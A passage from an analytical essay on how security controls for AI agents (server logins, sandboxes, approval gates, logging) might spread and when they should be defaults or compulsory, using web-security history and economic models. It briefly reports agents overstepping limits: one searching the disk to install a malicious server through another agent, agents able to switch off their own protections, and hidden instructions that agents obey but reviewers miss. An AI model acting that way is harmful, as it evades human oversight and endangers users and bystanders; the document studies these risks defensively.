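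| Jun 2022 – Jun 2026 | 0.22 | mid-2032 |

The forecast in the first row has already proved wrong. A forecaster who fitted the curve in March 2020 would have expected about 91% of sites to have a CSP by June 2026, but the real share was 20.8%. Someone who used only the counts from 2020 and 2022 would have expected 19.7%, which is very close. Growth from a tiny base did not predict later growth well, presumably because the first sites to adopt CSP had unusually keen or well-staffed security teams. Most agent controls are at that early stage now, so a year or two of rapid growth in one of them would be weak evidence of how widely it will be used in 2030.

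The curve is also based on the assumption that every site will eventually adopt the protection. If only 60% ever do, the same two counts give 2035 instead of 2032 as the date when half of all sites have it. If fewer than 50% ever do, that date never comes. It isn't yet possible to tell from the data which of these cases is right.

The curve also predicts only how many sites will send a policy, whatever it contains. The earlier estimate suggests that about one in five sites with a CSP gets real protection against injected scripts. At that rate, if half of all sites had a policy, about one in ten would be protected. That one-in-five share may rise as more sites use nonces. Helme also grades sites on their security headers overall, and the share with an A or A+ rose from 4.2% in 2022 to 8.8% in 2026. At that pace, half of all sites would have one of those grades around 2038.

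### Speeds of other protections

The same calculation, again with 819,002 sites as the base, gives very different speeds for protections other than CSP in the reference class.

| Protection | Period | Share at start and end | Rise in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect to HTTPS | 2015–2020 | 7.6% → 64.5% | 0.68 |
| Referrer-Policy | 2022–2026 | 8.7% → 28.0% | 0.35 |
| CSP | 2022–2026 | 9.7% → 20.8% | 0.22 |
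| HSTS | 2022–2026 | 23.0% → 30.9% | 0.10 |
| security.txt | 2022–2026 | 1.1% → 1.2% | 0.02 |

HTTPS started from a share similar to CSP's and spread three times as fast, with browser makers, governments and a free certificate service all promoting it. Referrer-Policy controls how much of a page's address the browser passes on when a visitor follows a link. Helme says that it takes little effort and is safe, and that web frameworks and delivery networks increasingly set it by default. The two protections that spread fastest are therefore the ones where someone other than the site's owner did part of the work or applied pressure.

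Fitting a curve to earlier counts can't predict some jumps in adoption, such as the one that came when Cloudflare put the Report-To header on more than a quarter of a million sites.

### Why some protections never take off

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) offers a theory of why secure protocols spread slowly. Many have network effects, meaning that each user benefits more as others join. The first users take on the full burden of adoption and get little in return, so everybody waits for others to join first.

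In one version of their model, a user's benefit is ln(1 + Qx), where x is the share of users who have adopted. Q equals e^M − 1, which makes M the benefit once everyone has adopted. If adoption costs c, it pays only when x is larger than

**(e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)**

Suppose M is 3 and c, the work required to adopt the protocol, is 1 in the same units. Adoption becomes worthwhile once 9% of users have joined, and after that it can spread without help. If c is 2, the tipping point rises to 33%. A moderate increase in the work required can therefore stall a protocol that would otherwise have spread, even though everyone would be better off if all adopted it.

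Authentication has an extra difficulty, which Ozment and Schechter illustrate with Bob, who receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. The email may be a forgery, or Alice may not sign her messages. If Bob rejects all unsigned email, he loses touch with everyone who hasn't adopted signatures, but if he accepts it, signatures give him very little protection. A host has the same problem with an unlabelled MCP tool, because it can't tell a dangerous tool from a harmless one whose author never added labels.

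SSH, which encrypts an administrator's remote connection to a server, spread quickly because an organisation that adopted it got nearly the whole benefit at once, whatever other organisations did. For security tools whose benefit depends on others adopting them too, Ozment and Schechter suggest requiring some users to adopt, paying part of the cost, or bundling the protection with something people already want.

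They expected a combination of such measures to bring widespread adoption of DNSSEC "by those who would benefit from it". Twenty years later, 9% of the sites in Helme's crawl have DNSSEC. The forecast is hard to call wrong because it had no date, and anyone who hasn't adopted DNSSEC might be someone who wouldn't benefit.

Like SSH, sandboxes and approval prompts in the host protect the user who has them, even if nobody else uses them. Annotations and elicitation have network effects, since a server's label or question achieves nothing unless the host acts on it. The theory therefore suggests that host controls have a better chance of being adopted. But network effects can't be the whole explanation for slow adoption, because CSP has none. Browsers already enforce it, so a site gets the full benefit on the first day, yet the work and the risk of breaking pages are enough to slow adoption.

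Bundling a protection with something users want may matter most for agents. Claude Code's auto mode includes a safety check, but many users probably want it because it interrupts them less. Anthropic reports that in companies that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. Those users may already have been more productive, but a protection that people associate with faster work has an advantage that CSP lacked.

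### The case for expecting the web's history to repeat

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) argues directly for the analogy between early internet protocols and agent protocols. The internet's designers built its early protocols for a small, trusting community and left security for later. By the time secure versions existed, the insecure ones were widely used, and replacing them was slow. IPv6, standardised in 1998 to succeed the internet's original addressing system, still serves only about half of users. A system for verifying the routes that data takes between networks has only recently reached 50% coverage.

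They see both practical and economic obstacles. The practical ones include the cost of the work and the need to stay compatible with old software. The economic ones include the tendency, described by Ozment and Schechter, to wait for others to adopt first, and the habit of comparing the price of security with a free, insecure version.

MCP already has examples of the first kind. One is the error-prone dynamic registration, which remains as a fallback for older software. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official SDKs pass a start-up command from the host's configuration to the operating system without checking it. One proposed fix would have let hosts start only verified servers, which would have stopped every existing local server from starting. Anthropic replied that passing the command unchecked was not a flaw in MCP and that the host's developer was responsible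 for safeguards.

Bucknall and colleagues claim to have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that it already has one. They also note that private companies built MCP in months, whereas public money funded the internet's protocols over decades, and that MCP had about 70,000 potential servers 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach that many hosts. If the argument is right, the period in which MCP is still easy to change is correspondingly short.

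### Reasons to expect faster uptake than on the web

**A few companies control the main hosts.** These companies make the best-known coding agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has overseen MCP since December 2025, gives a board seat to each of its eight top-paying members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such a group could agree on a common default much more easily than the hundreds of thousands of site owners who decide separately about CSP. It may not, since most of the open-source applications that Yao and colleagues studied still have no approval step by default. Nobody has published what share of agent use goes through each host.

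**Makers can change defaults quickly.** Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, and began switching it on a week later. On 22 October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Google, by contrast, took four years to turn Chrome's optional warning about unencrypted sites into a default.

This advantage is mostly limited to hosts. A new default in an SDK reaches an application only when its developer installs the new version, and an operator who put a tool server online last year may never update it.

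**AI can do the configuration.** In Roth and colleagues' study, the developers who struggled with CSP had to find and rewrite scripts by hand, a task coding agents now do well. Agents can also audit settings. Yao and colleagues used them to trace the approval defaults of 41 hosts. But AI has had little visible effect on CSP adoption so far. AI coding assistants came into wide use between 2022 and 2026, and the log-odds of CSP adoption rose about as fast in those years as in the two before. The best assistants are recent, so the effect may still come.

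Making these policies correct is harder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that systems that turn plain-language instructions into formal security policies usually rely on a language model whose output nobody validates. AI could therefore raise the share of deployments with a policy faster than the share with a good one, as happened with Content Security Policy (CSP) even without AI.

**Companies can impose settings on their staff.** Anthropic reports that Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further, though so far only as a design. A company would place a small program beside each agent to intercept all its requests, and would set the rules centrally, where the agent can't change them.

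The history of HTTPS suggests a limit to how much corporate buyers' requirements can protect everyone else. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and merchants did. This protected payments but did not lead the rest of the web to adopt HTTPS. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for websites, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

### Reasons to expect slower or weaker protection

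**New tools appear faster than developers secure them.** MCP's official registry lists 29,242 GitHub repositories. Each new server needs its own login and labels, so the share of servers with protection can fall even if nobody removes protection from existing ones. Suppose 60% of 10,000 servers require a login. If another 10,000 appear and only 40% of those require one, the share drops to 50%.

**The right policy changes with the task.** A website's owner knows which scripts the site needs and can write one policy for every visitor. A general-purpose agent may fix a bug and then book a flight, and it often learns what a task requires only while doing it, so nobody can list the permissions it will need in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with phone apps, whose developers can write such a list because each app does a fixed set of things.

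Broad rules that fit every task still help, but they miss a lot. Tran and colleagues point out that a fixed rule can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. Narrow rules need constant work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

**Many agent controls interrupt people.** An approval gate works only by stopping someone, whereas visitors never notice a working CSP. Many Claude Code users had found ways around the approval prompts, and the payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

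These points suggest forecasting tool servers and SDK-based applications separately from the major hosts. The first group is much like websites, in that many small developers each have to do some work and rarely hear about it if they don't. The web's adoption speeds are therefore a fair guide, and the rapid arrival of new tools is a reason to expect the slower ones. Protection in the major hosts depends on decisions by a few companies, which can raise it within weeks, and on how many users then switch it off.

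### A rough estimate for human approval

The studies of approval allow an estimate of how many dangerous tool calls a person would stop today. In Yao and colleagues' pairs of destructive tools and applications, either the host or the server asks a person in about 35% of cases by default. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Multiplying the two gives

0.348 × 0.136 = 0.047, or about 5%

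If every host prompted for every tool not labelled safe, a person would be asked in about 95% of pairs. The table shows the effect of that change, and of having auto mode's classifier do the checking instead. The classifier caught 89% of the testers' dangerous commands.

| Where a check takes place | People check (13.6% caught) | Classifier checks (89% caught) |
|---|---|---|
| As now, 35% of pairs | 5% | 31% |
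| Unless a label says the tool is safe, 95% of pairs | 13% | 84% |

Either change alone still lets most of the dangerous calls through. Prompting people nearly everywhere lets 87% through, and the better check lets 69% through if it runs only where people are prompted today.

These figures come from different populations, and nobody has measured any of the four results directly. The 35% is a share of software combinations, not of actual calls. Both catch rates come from shell commands in a test environment, so they may not hold for an MCP tool that deletes a customer record. The table is useful for comparing the changes, but the individual percentages could be far off.

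The human catch rate is the most doubtful input. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes an online game in which players made about 40,000 decisions of the same kind and caught roughly two-thirds of the threats. The players knew to look for threats, but people at work usually aren't looking for them. With a catch rate of two-thirds, the left-hand column would read 23% and 63% instead of 5% and 13%.

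People may also pay less attention as prompts increase. The testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands once they had seen 50 or more prompts. If prompting for nearly every tool made everyone that inattentive, people would stop about 5% of dangerous calls (0.95 × 0.05). That is no better than today, and users would have far more prompts to answer.

The classifier's rate is uncertain too. In Yang and colleagues' test, the classifier missed 54% of the actions that exceeded limits the user hadn't stated. At that rate, the 84% would fall to about 44%. The table's figures also apply only if nobody switches the check off. If a quarter of sessions bypassed it, as in Claude Code before August, the 84% would fall to 63% and the 13% to 10%.

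### Conditional forecasts

Writing for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical direction, Thaler (2017) warns in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* that timelines for such changes are "notoriously difficult to predict". The forecasts below therefore depend on who makes the decision, and each is tied to a repeatable measurement. The ranges are judgements informed by the web's record and should contain the result about four times in five.

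| Condition | What to measure | 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opt-in:** operators still decide for themselves | Internet-visible tool servers that require a credential | 59% | 50–70% at the end of 2028 |
| **Opt-in:** server authors still decide for themselves | Destructive tools whose server asks a person by default | 0.7% | 0.5–5% at the end of 2028 |
| **Platform default:** auto mode remains Claude Code's default | Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% | 8–20% at the end of 2027 |
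| **Compulsory:** by the end of 2027, a major host refuses remote servers that accept anonymous callers | Affected servers that require a credential | – | 80–97% at the end of 2028 |

The first forecast would be wrong if a repeat of Zhou and colleagues' scan found a share outside the range. If the share grew as fast as CSP adoption has recently, it would reach about 70% by then. The lower end of the range allows for many new servers set up by people who follow a quick-start guide and never add a login.

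The second forecast can be tested on a new sample from MCP's registry, coded the way Yao and colleagues coded theirs. If adoption grew as fast as CSP's has since 2022, the share would rise from 0.7% to about 1.1%. At CSP's much faster pace before 2020, it would reach about 3.5%. The forecast range is wider than these two figures because the 0.7% comes from tools in only eight repositories. Even at the top of the range, 95 of every 100 destructive tools would have no label from the server.

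The third forecast assumes that most people used bypass mode to avoid prompts, which auto mode largely removes. Some will keep using bypass mode because they work in containers or had already made it their default. A share above 20% would suggest that people dislike being blocked as much as being asked. Only Anthropic can publish this figure, and it doesn't have to.

The approval estimate gives a rough idea of the protection if other large hosts added similar checks. A classifier that covers 95% of pairs, catches 46–93% of dangerous calls and stays on in 80–92% of sessions would stop about 35–80% of dangerous calls overall. With today's hosts and people doing the checking, the range is about 2–25%. To test either range, a host maker would have to plant harmless imitations of dangerous calls in real sessions and count how many got through.

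The forecast for compulsory login relies mainly on GitHub, where nearly 95% of the contributors who had to adopt two-factor login did so. The count should include all servers that the host could connect to when it announced the rule and that are still running at the end of 2028. Counting only the servers the host still accepts would give nearly 100% by definition. A result below 80% would suggest that many operators would rather lose the host's users than add a login.

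Such a rule would probably have a smaller effect on tool servers as a whole, as GitHub's did on its users as a whole, because many operators don't depend on any one host. It also wouldn't guarantee that the logins work properly. All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw, and a rule that checks only whether a login exists gives operators no new reason to fix flaws in the login. If the test were repeated at the end of 2028, more than half of the servers would probably still have a flaw, unless the host also checked for flaws before connecting.

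The biggest uncertainty is which of these conditions will hold, and extrapolating a growth curve won't resolve it. Of the 25 applications that Yao and colleagues examined, nine now ask the user or run an automatic check before an ordinary destructive call. By the end of 2028, that number will probably be between 10 and 18. Automatic checks remove the main objection to a safer default, but each maker has to build or buy one. Mozilla and Apple also both withdrew a safer default after it broke things for their users.

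## When an agent control should be on by default and when it should be compulsory

A control is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs in delay and broken work. But the person who decides whether to switch it on often bears the whole cost and only part of the harm. Three quantities describe the problem:

- **B** is the expected harm that the control prevents per action.
- **x** is the share of that harm that would fall on other people.
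- **c** is what the control costs the person who decides, per action.

A developer who considers only their own interests switches the control on if

**B(1 − x) > c**

Everybody taken together gains if

**B > c**

If c lies between B(1 − x) and B, the control is worthwhile but the developer leaves it off.

### An approval gate that a developer leaves off

Suppose one in 1,000 of the deletions that a coding assistant proposes would destroy data somebody needs, at an average loss of $5,000. An approval gate stops 40% of these mistakes, so B is $5,000 × 0.001 × 0.4 = $2. Answering the prompt takes about a minute, which costs the developer $1. If 70% of the harm falls on colleagues and customers, the gate saves the developer only $0.60 per deletion, so the developer leaves it off. Over 10,000 deletions, the developer saves $10,000 in time but loses $6,000 to extra damage, and colleagues and customers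 lose $14,000.

A compulsory gate would fix this, but so would several other changes. If a clearer prompt halved the time to answer, c would fall to $0.50 and the developer would switch the gate on voluntarily. The developer would also switch it on if the law made them pay for more than half of the harm.

The quality of the check matters even more. With the 89% catch rate of Claude Code's classifier, B would be $4.45, and the developer's own share, about $1.34, would exceed the gate's cost. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's human testers, B would be only $0.68, so the gate would cost more than it saved, and making it compulsory would leave people worse off.

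The rule also assumes that developers work out what they stand to gain, and many never do, like the companies that had never considered switching to HTTPS. A default is enough in such cases, because developers who do think about the control have no reason to turn it off. But when most of the harm falls on others, a well-informed developer has a reason to turn off even a good default.

### When costs differ between users

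The same gate can cost some users much more than others. Suppose 90% of users lose $1 per deletion, as before, and the other 10% lose $6 because their agents work overnight and a held call stops the job until morning.

| Policy | Average gain per deletion |
|---|---|
| Everyone must use the gate | 0.9 × (2 − 1) + 0.1 × (2 − 6) = $0.50 |
| On by default, and only overnight users switch it off | 0.9 × (2 − 1) = $0.90 |
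| On by default, and half of the daytime users switch it off too | 0.45 × (2 − 1) = $0.45 |

The default beats the strict rule as long as fewer than about 44% of daytime users switch the gate off. Claude Code's figures fall on both sides of that threshold. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, but 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about a command.

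A rule avoids this uncertainty if users must pay or do some work to get an exception. A daytime user saves $0.40 by avoiding the gate, and an overnight user saves $5.40. If the exception costs $0.50 per deletion, only overnight users will want it, and the average gain is $0.85. Instead of charging a fee, a host could let users drop the gate only inside a container, which takes time to set up and also limits the damage. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* analyses a similar arrangement in which software makers give a discount to customers who accept automatic updates instead of deciding for themselves.

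### Why compulsory patching did badly in theory

Economists studied the same choice for security patches in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (Tunca and August, 2004). They modelled users who decide whether to install patches, at some cost to themselves. Users who don't patch make the network less safe for everyone else. Tunca and August found that compulsory patching generally lowers both the vendor's profits and the total benefit to society.

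The published version of *Network Software Security and User Incentives* compares compulsory patching with a rebate for users who patch, a tax on using the software, and leaving users alone. For paid software, the rebate works best when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high, and leaving users alone works best when either is low. For free software, the rebate works best when both are low, and the tax works best otherwise. Compulsory patching isn't the best option in any of these cases. Government Technology explained that a compulsory rule discourages people from using the software.

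This is a serious argument against forcing every user of an agent to answer prompts, since users who find them burdensome could move to a host without them. It is a weaker argument against rules for makers. In the model, each user pays to patch, but a host maker can build a sandbox once for all its users. Leaving can also be harder than complying, as nearly all the contributors whom GitHub required to use two-factor login complied.

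### Defaults and required choices

People also put off decisions that would benefit them. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American company that required new employees to state on a form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. Only 5% failed to return the form. In November 1997 the company moved to a telephone system, and employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among employees who had been required to choose than among those hired after the change. The company improved the plan when it dropped the requirement, so the true effect was probably larger.

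Reminders achieved much less. At another company, researchers sent a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined the plan. Over the next four months, 3.3% of the 123 people who answered joined, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. If developers behave similarly, a security guide that recommends a sandbox will have little effect on how many use one.

Carroll and colleagues also modeled which arrangement serves people best. A default near the middle suits people with similar needs. A required choice suits people whose needs differ widely and who tend to procrastinate, as long as they understand the question. If they don't, a default chosen by someone better informed is better.

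For agents, this suggests asking developers about some settings and choosing others for them. A developer knows which database the assistant needs, so the host can prompt for it at set-up. Few developers can judge a list of permitted system calls, so the host's maker should choose the list. Even sensible questions can fail, though, as when Yan's participants set most of their rules to "ask".

In the model, the best default can also lie at one extreme, because the people it suits least change it at once. A sandbox that blocks the network works this way. A developer whose tests need the network finds out within minutes and can allow the right address, but nobody notices a sandbox that allows everything.

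The savings model includes only the employee's own loss. It can justify a default or a required choice, but a ban on opting out needs another reason, such as harm to other people.

### Controls that install in one step

Before a control becomes compulsory, its makers can try to make it easier to adopt. Carroll and colleagues describe employers who sent staff a postcard with the savings rate and investments already filled in, so staff only had to sign and post it. The postcard and a similar web page raised participation in the savings plan by 10 to 25 percentage points.

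In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tried the same idea with Pi, the coding agent whose makers left out a sandbox on principle. He added a sandbox, a list of forbidden commands, and a scanner for malicious skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent. One command installs Pi with all three.

Pi's score on the 14 tests aimed at these controls rose from 8.5 to 14 points. Claude Code also scored 14 with similar controls that Gore had set up separately, and Codex scored 10.5. The tests checked only whether each control worked at all, and Gore describes the result as a demonstration rather than a finished product.

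The work also showed that controls can interfere with each other. Gore dropped a filter for malicious text after it flagged the skill scanner as an attack and blocked it. On Codex, the sandbox's network filter conflicted with Codex's own and never worked. In Claude Code, the filter cut the agent off from its model until he allowed more addresses. Whoever bundles the controls can solve such problems once, so that developers don't each run into them.

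Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), security researchers at IBM, also favour ready-made protections. For *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, they tested two commercial agent products and found serious weaknesses in both. They conclude that agents have become too complex for typical developers to secure, so developers need tools such as prebuilt sandboxes more than demands for "secure development".

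Bundling may be enough when the main burden is setting up the control, but it helps less when the control keeps taking up time. Gore's skill scans took between about two and eight minutes, compared with under 30 seconds for the same tasks without a scan. People in a hurry may switch the scanner off even if it was easy to install.

### Six tests for a stronger rule

The decision rule leads to six tests.

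| Test | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The harm is hard to undo | Backups and refunds can't reduce it afterwards |
| Much of it falls on outsiders | People have a reason to leave the control off at others' expense |
| Few people use the control voluntarily | Otherwise a stronger rule changes little |
| The control breaks little in trials | Its cost is low for most users |
| An exception is available | Users with unusually high costs can avoid them |
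| The control works, and somebody can verify it | The harm prevented is real |

A control should be on by default if it passes the tests on voluntary use, breakage and effectiveness, and if users can switch it off. It should be compulsory only if it passes all six tests, because users harmed by a bad rule can't correct it themselves.

The last test also addresses the worry that compulsory controls lead to box-ticking. If only a share q of the controls added under a rule work, the rule is worthwhile only when **qB > c**. In the approval example, more than half would have to work. Gmail's rules for bulk senders illustrate the danger, since they accept a DMARC record even if it contains no instruction to block forged mail. An inspector can avoid this by testing what the control does, for example by trying to call a tool without logging in, or by having a program inside the sandbox try to write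 to a forbidden folder.

The current evidence on four agent controls looks like this:

| | Server login | Sandbox | Approval of destructive calls | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard to undo?** | Yes, leaked data stays leaked | Often | Often | Yes, nobody can recreate a missing log |
| **Harm to outsiders** | High | Moderate | Varies with the data | High |
| **Present use** | 59% of visible servers | 38% of agent projects use strong isolation | 9 of 25 applications ask or check by default | 60% of agent projects keep some record |
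| **Breakage** | Little evidence | No published rate | Many prompts | Probably low |
| **Possible exception** | Public data | Disposable machines | Actions that users can undo | Sensitive contents |

### Server authentication should be compulsory except for public data

Logins should be compulsory for any tool server that reveals private information or changes anything. Zhou and colleagues found an open company database, and the people whose details were in it had no say in whether it required a login. A server that only offers weather forecasts should be allowed to stay open.

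The strongest objection to compulsory authentication is that small developers often write tool servers in their spare time and may not know how to set up OAuth. A hosting platform can do it for them, as Smithery does. A static key is less secure than OAuth, but it takes far less work and would also satisfy a basic rule. The rule should therefore specify what a server must prevent and let its operator choose the method.

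The weakest premise is that a login added under pressure would keep attackers out. Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in every OAuth server they tested. But even a flawed login usually forces the attacker to take an extra step, such as tricking a user into opening a link, while an open server gives its data to anyone who finds the address.

### Sandboxes should be on by default, and compulsory for unattended agents

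Most of the files that a sandbox protects belong to the person running the agent, which is a reason to let that person decide whether to use one. But some of the harm can reach other people. In one of Gore's tests, Pi was running without a sandbox when it got a request to install a malicious tool server. Pi doesn't support such servers, so it searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. On a shared machine, that copy could have belonged to a colleague. Stolen keys can also give an attacker access to a whole company.

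A reasonable rule would let users give up either the sandbox or the approval step, but not both. A developer who reads every command could work without a sandbox. Someone who wants the agent to work without approvals would have to run it in a sandbox. Anthropic already recommends this for bypass mode but doesn't enforce it. A disposable machine with no valuable data or passwords would count as a sandbox.

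People may try to get around such a rule, as they did with approval prompts, but they have less reason to with a sandbox, which interrupts only when a command needs something outside its boundary. The agent itself may be the bigger problem. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an agent with all of its user's powers can change its own configuration and switch off its protections, so the setting has to be stored where the agent can't write.

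The case for this default depends most on low breakage. Codex already ships with its sandbox on, so the default is feasible, but OpenAI hasn't published how many commands the sandbox breaks or how many users turn it off. If it often breaks ordinary projects, users will allow everything so they can get their work done, much as website owners added unsafe-inline to their policies.

### Approval should be on by default, and compulsory for a short list of actions

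Hosts should have a person or a classifier check destructive calls by default. The check shouldn't be compulsory for every tool that might be destructive, because people stop reading prompts when they get too many. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) told the US government that no single configuration suits every deployment. An agent that only trusted employees can instruct needs different limits from one that reads strangers' emails.

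They make a useful distinction between reversible actions, such as drafting an email or proposing a code change, and irreversible ones, such as transferring funds. A compulsory check makes sense for a short list of irreversible actions that affect other people, such as deleting a live customer database or making a large payment. The service that carries out the action should enforce the check by requiring a confirmation that the agent can't give. According to PocketOS's founder, the company's provider had no such step.

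The weakest assumption behind approval prompts is that the person asked will notice the danger. Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers could hide instructions in a text where the agent would read them but a human reviewer would not see them. One development team had treated a user's request for a review as consent to everything the agent then did. Prompts can fail in both ways even when users are careful.

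For deletions, it may be better to make recovery compulsory. If a database service had to keep deleted tables for a week, a developer who approved a deletion by mistake would spend an hour restoring the data instead of losing it. Nobody would have to answer a prompt, because the exception for reversible actions would cover most deletions. Compulsory recovery doesn't help with leaked data or sent messages, and the service would need a faster procedure for people with a legal right to have their data erased.

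### Logging should be compulsory for organisations

A log seldom prevents harm directly, but it helps people find the cause, repair the damage and stop it happening again. Much of that benefit goes to others, such as customers who want to know whether an agent read their records. The organisation may even prefer not to have evidence against itself. So x is unusually high, and organisations are likely to log too little if logging is voluntary.

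Logging seems to be a small burden, since it interrupts nobody. Many projects already have some of the necessary software, but ordinary logs aren't enough. In the systems that Eykholt and colleagues tested, monitoring tools didn't flag the attacks because the agents' actions came from trusted internal machines. The developers also hadn't always recorded what the agent was trying to do, which makes its behaviour harder to explain later.

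Organisations whose agents handle other people's data or money should have to keep a log that the agent can't alter. A hobbyist's agent could have logging on by default, with a way to turn it off.

The weakest premise in the case for compulsory logging is that logging has few drawbacks. A full record may contain passwords, medical details and private messages, which makes it a target for thieves. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that respects users' privacy as an open research problem. Until better methods exist, a rule should require organisations to record the time, tool, target and result of each action, but let them leave out the contents.

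### Who can make a control compulsory

| Party | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specification body | Change SHOULD to MUST | It can't enforce the change |
| SDK maker | Refuse to run a destructive tool until the developer adds an approval step | Developers can stay on an old version |
| Host maker | Refuse to connect to open servers | Users can move to another host |
| Hosting platform | Put a login in front of every server | Operators can host elsewhere |
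| Company administrator | Lock the settings on staff computers | It covers only one company |
| Insurer | Make cover depend on a control | The insurer has to verify it |
| Court | Make a company pay for harm | It acts after the damage |
| Legislator | Require a control and fine those who lack it | Laws are slow to write and change |

Few people would have to agree to a stricter MCP specification. According to Bucknall and colleagues, two lead maintainers have final authority over it for life, and six core maintainers make the technical decisions. All of them work for the eight companies that dominate the foundation overseeing MCP. This could speed up security improvements, but outsiders cannot remove maintainers who block a measure their employers dislike.

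Hosts would still have to reject software that ignored the new wording. As intermediate steps, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that MCP's official SDKs could warn users before their agent connects to an unverified server, and that large companies and government agencies could buy only from suppliers whose critical servers are certified. The Frontier Model Forum describes a milder practice already in use, in which developers offer a directory of vetted tools but let customers add others.

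A rule can also lock in a poor design. In the 1980s, European governments and large computer companies backed a set of network standards called OSI, which committees specified in detail before anyone had working versions. The simpler internet protocols spread anyway. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were using internet email to arrange their own work, and American and European requirements to use OSI gradually disappeared.

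MCP's maintainers came close to a similar mistake with dynamic registration, the error-prone part of OAuth that they introduced in March 2025 and began to replace in November. If they had made it compulsory, thousands of operators might have installed a flawed login and then had to replace it. This is a good reason to require a result, such as refusing anonymous callers, and let operators choose the method.

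Waiting also has risks. Hayum and colleagues warn that companies may adopt agents unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Rules written in the weeks after a disaster are unlikely to have been trialled or to contain well-chosen exceptions.

### Legal and standards requirements

The Cyber Resilience Act of the European Union (2024) is the clearest example of a law about defaults. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 to products with digital elements, a category that includes software. Where they are relevant to a product's risks, its maker must:

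- supply it with a secure default configuration and a way to return to that configuration
- protect it from unauthorised access, for example through authentication
- install security updates automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out
- record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, with a way for the user to opt out

The Act therefore requires makers to supply controls that are on by default for users. This fits the argument for a default with exceptions, since most of the cost falls on a company that can spread it over many customers. A maker and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a product made to order.

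The Act doesn't mention approval gates or explain what a secure default means for an agent. Each maker has to work that out from a risk assessment, so two makers could reach different answers. A coding agent that a company sells in the EU should fall under the Act, but many tool servers probably won't, because the Act largely excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Products already on the market in December 2027 have to meet the main requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards.

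The Act affects SDK makers who leave safety to application developers. The maker of a product meant to become part of other products must give the companies that build on it the information they need to comply. An SDK maker could still leave approval switched off in some circumstances, but would have a harder time justifying documentation that never mentions the approval feature.

Makers of digital products have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Their reports may eventually show which missing controls lead to real attacks.

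American standards for agents are mostly voluntary. In Secure by Design, guidance first published in 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked software makers to make products that are safe when first installed. It suggested replacing "hardening guides" on how to add protection with "loosening guides" on the risks of removing it. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme on standards for AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues report that the programme has so far supported a paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions, and a request for comments on agent security, neither of which is binding.

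Voluntary recommendations have had little success with AI companies before. *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a review of six major developers half a year after the Center recommended safeguards for other companies that build on their models. None of the six developers had made the recommended changes. However, the Center was judging its own proposals, and some developers may have had good reasons to reject them.

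Courts could also change the incentives without a new law. If a court made an AI company pay for harm its agents did to outsiders, other companies would have to expect the same. In the decision rule, x would fall, and those companies would have a reason to switch on more controls. But a ruling about a company's own tests of its agents might not settle who is responsible when a customer leaves a sandbox off.
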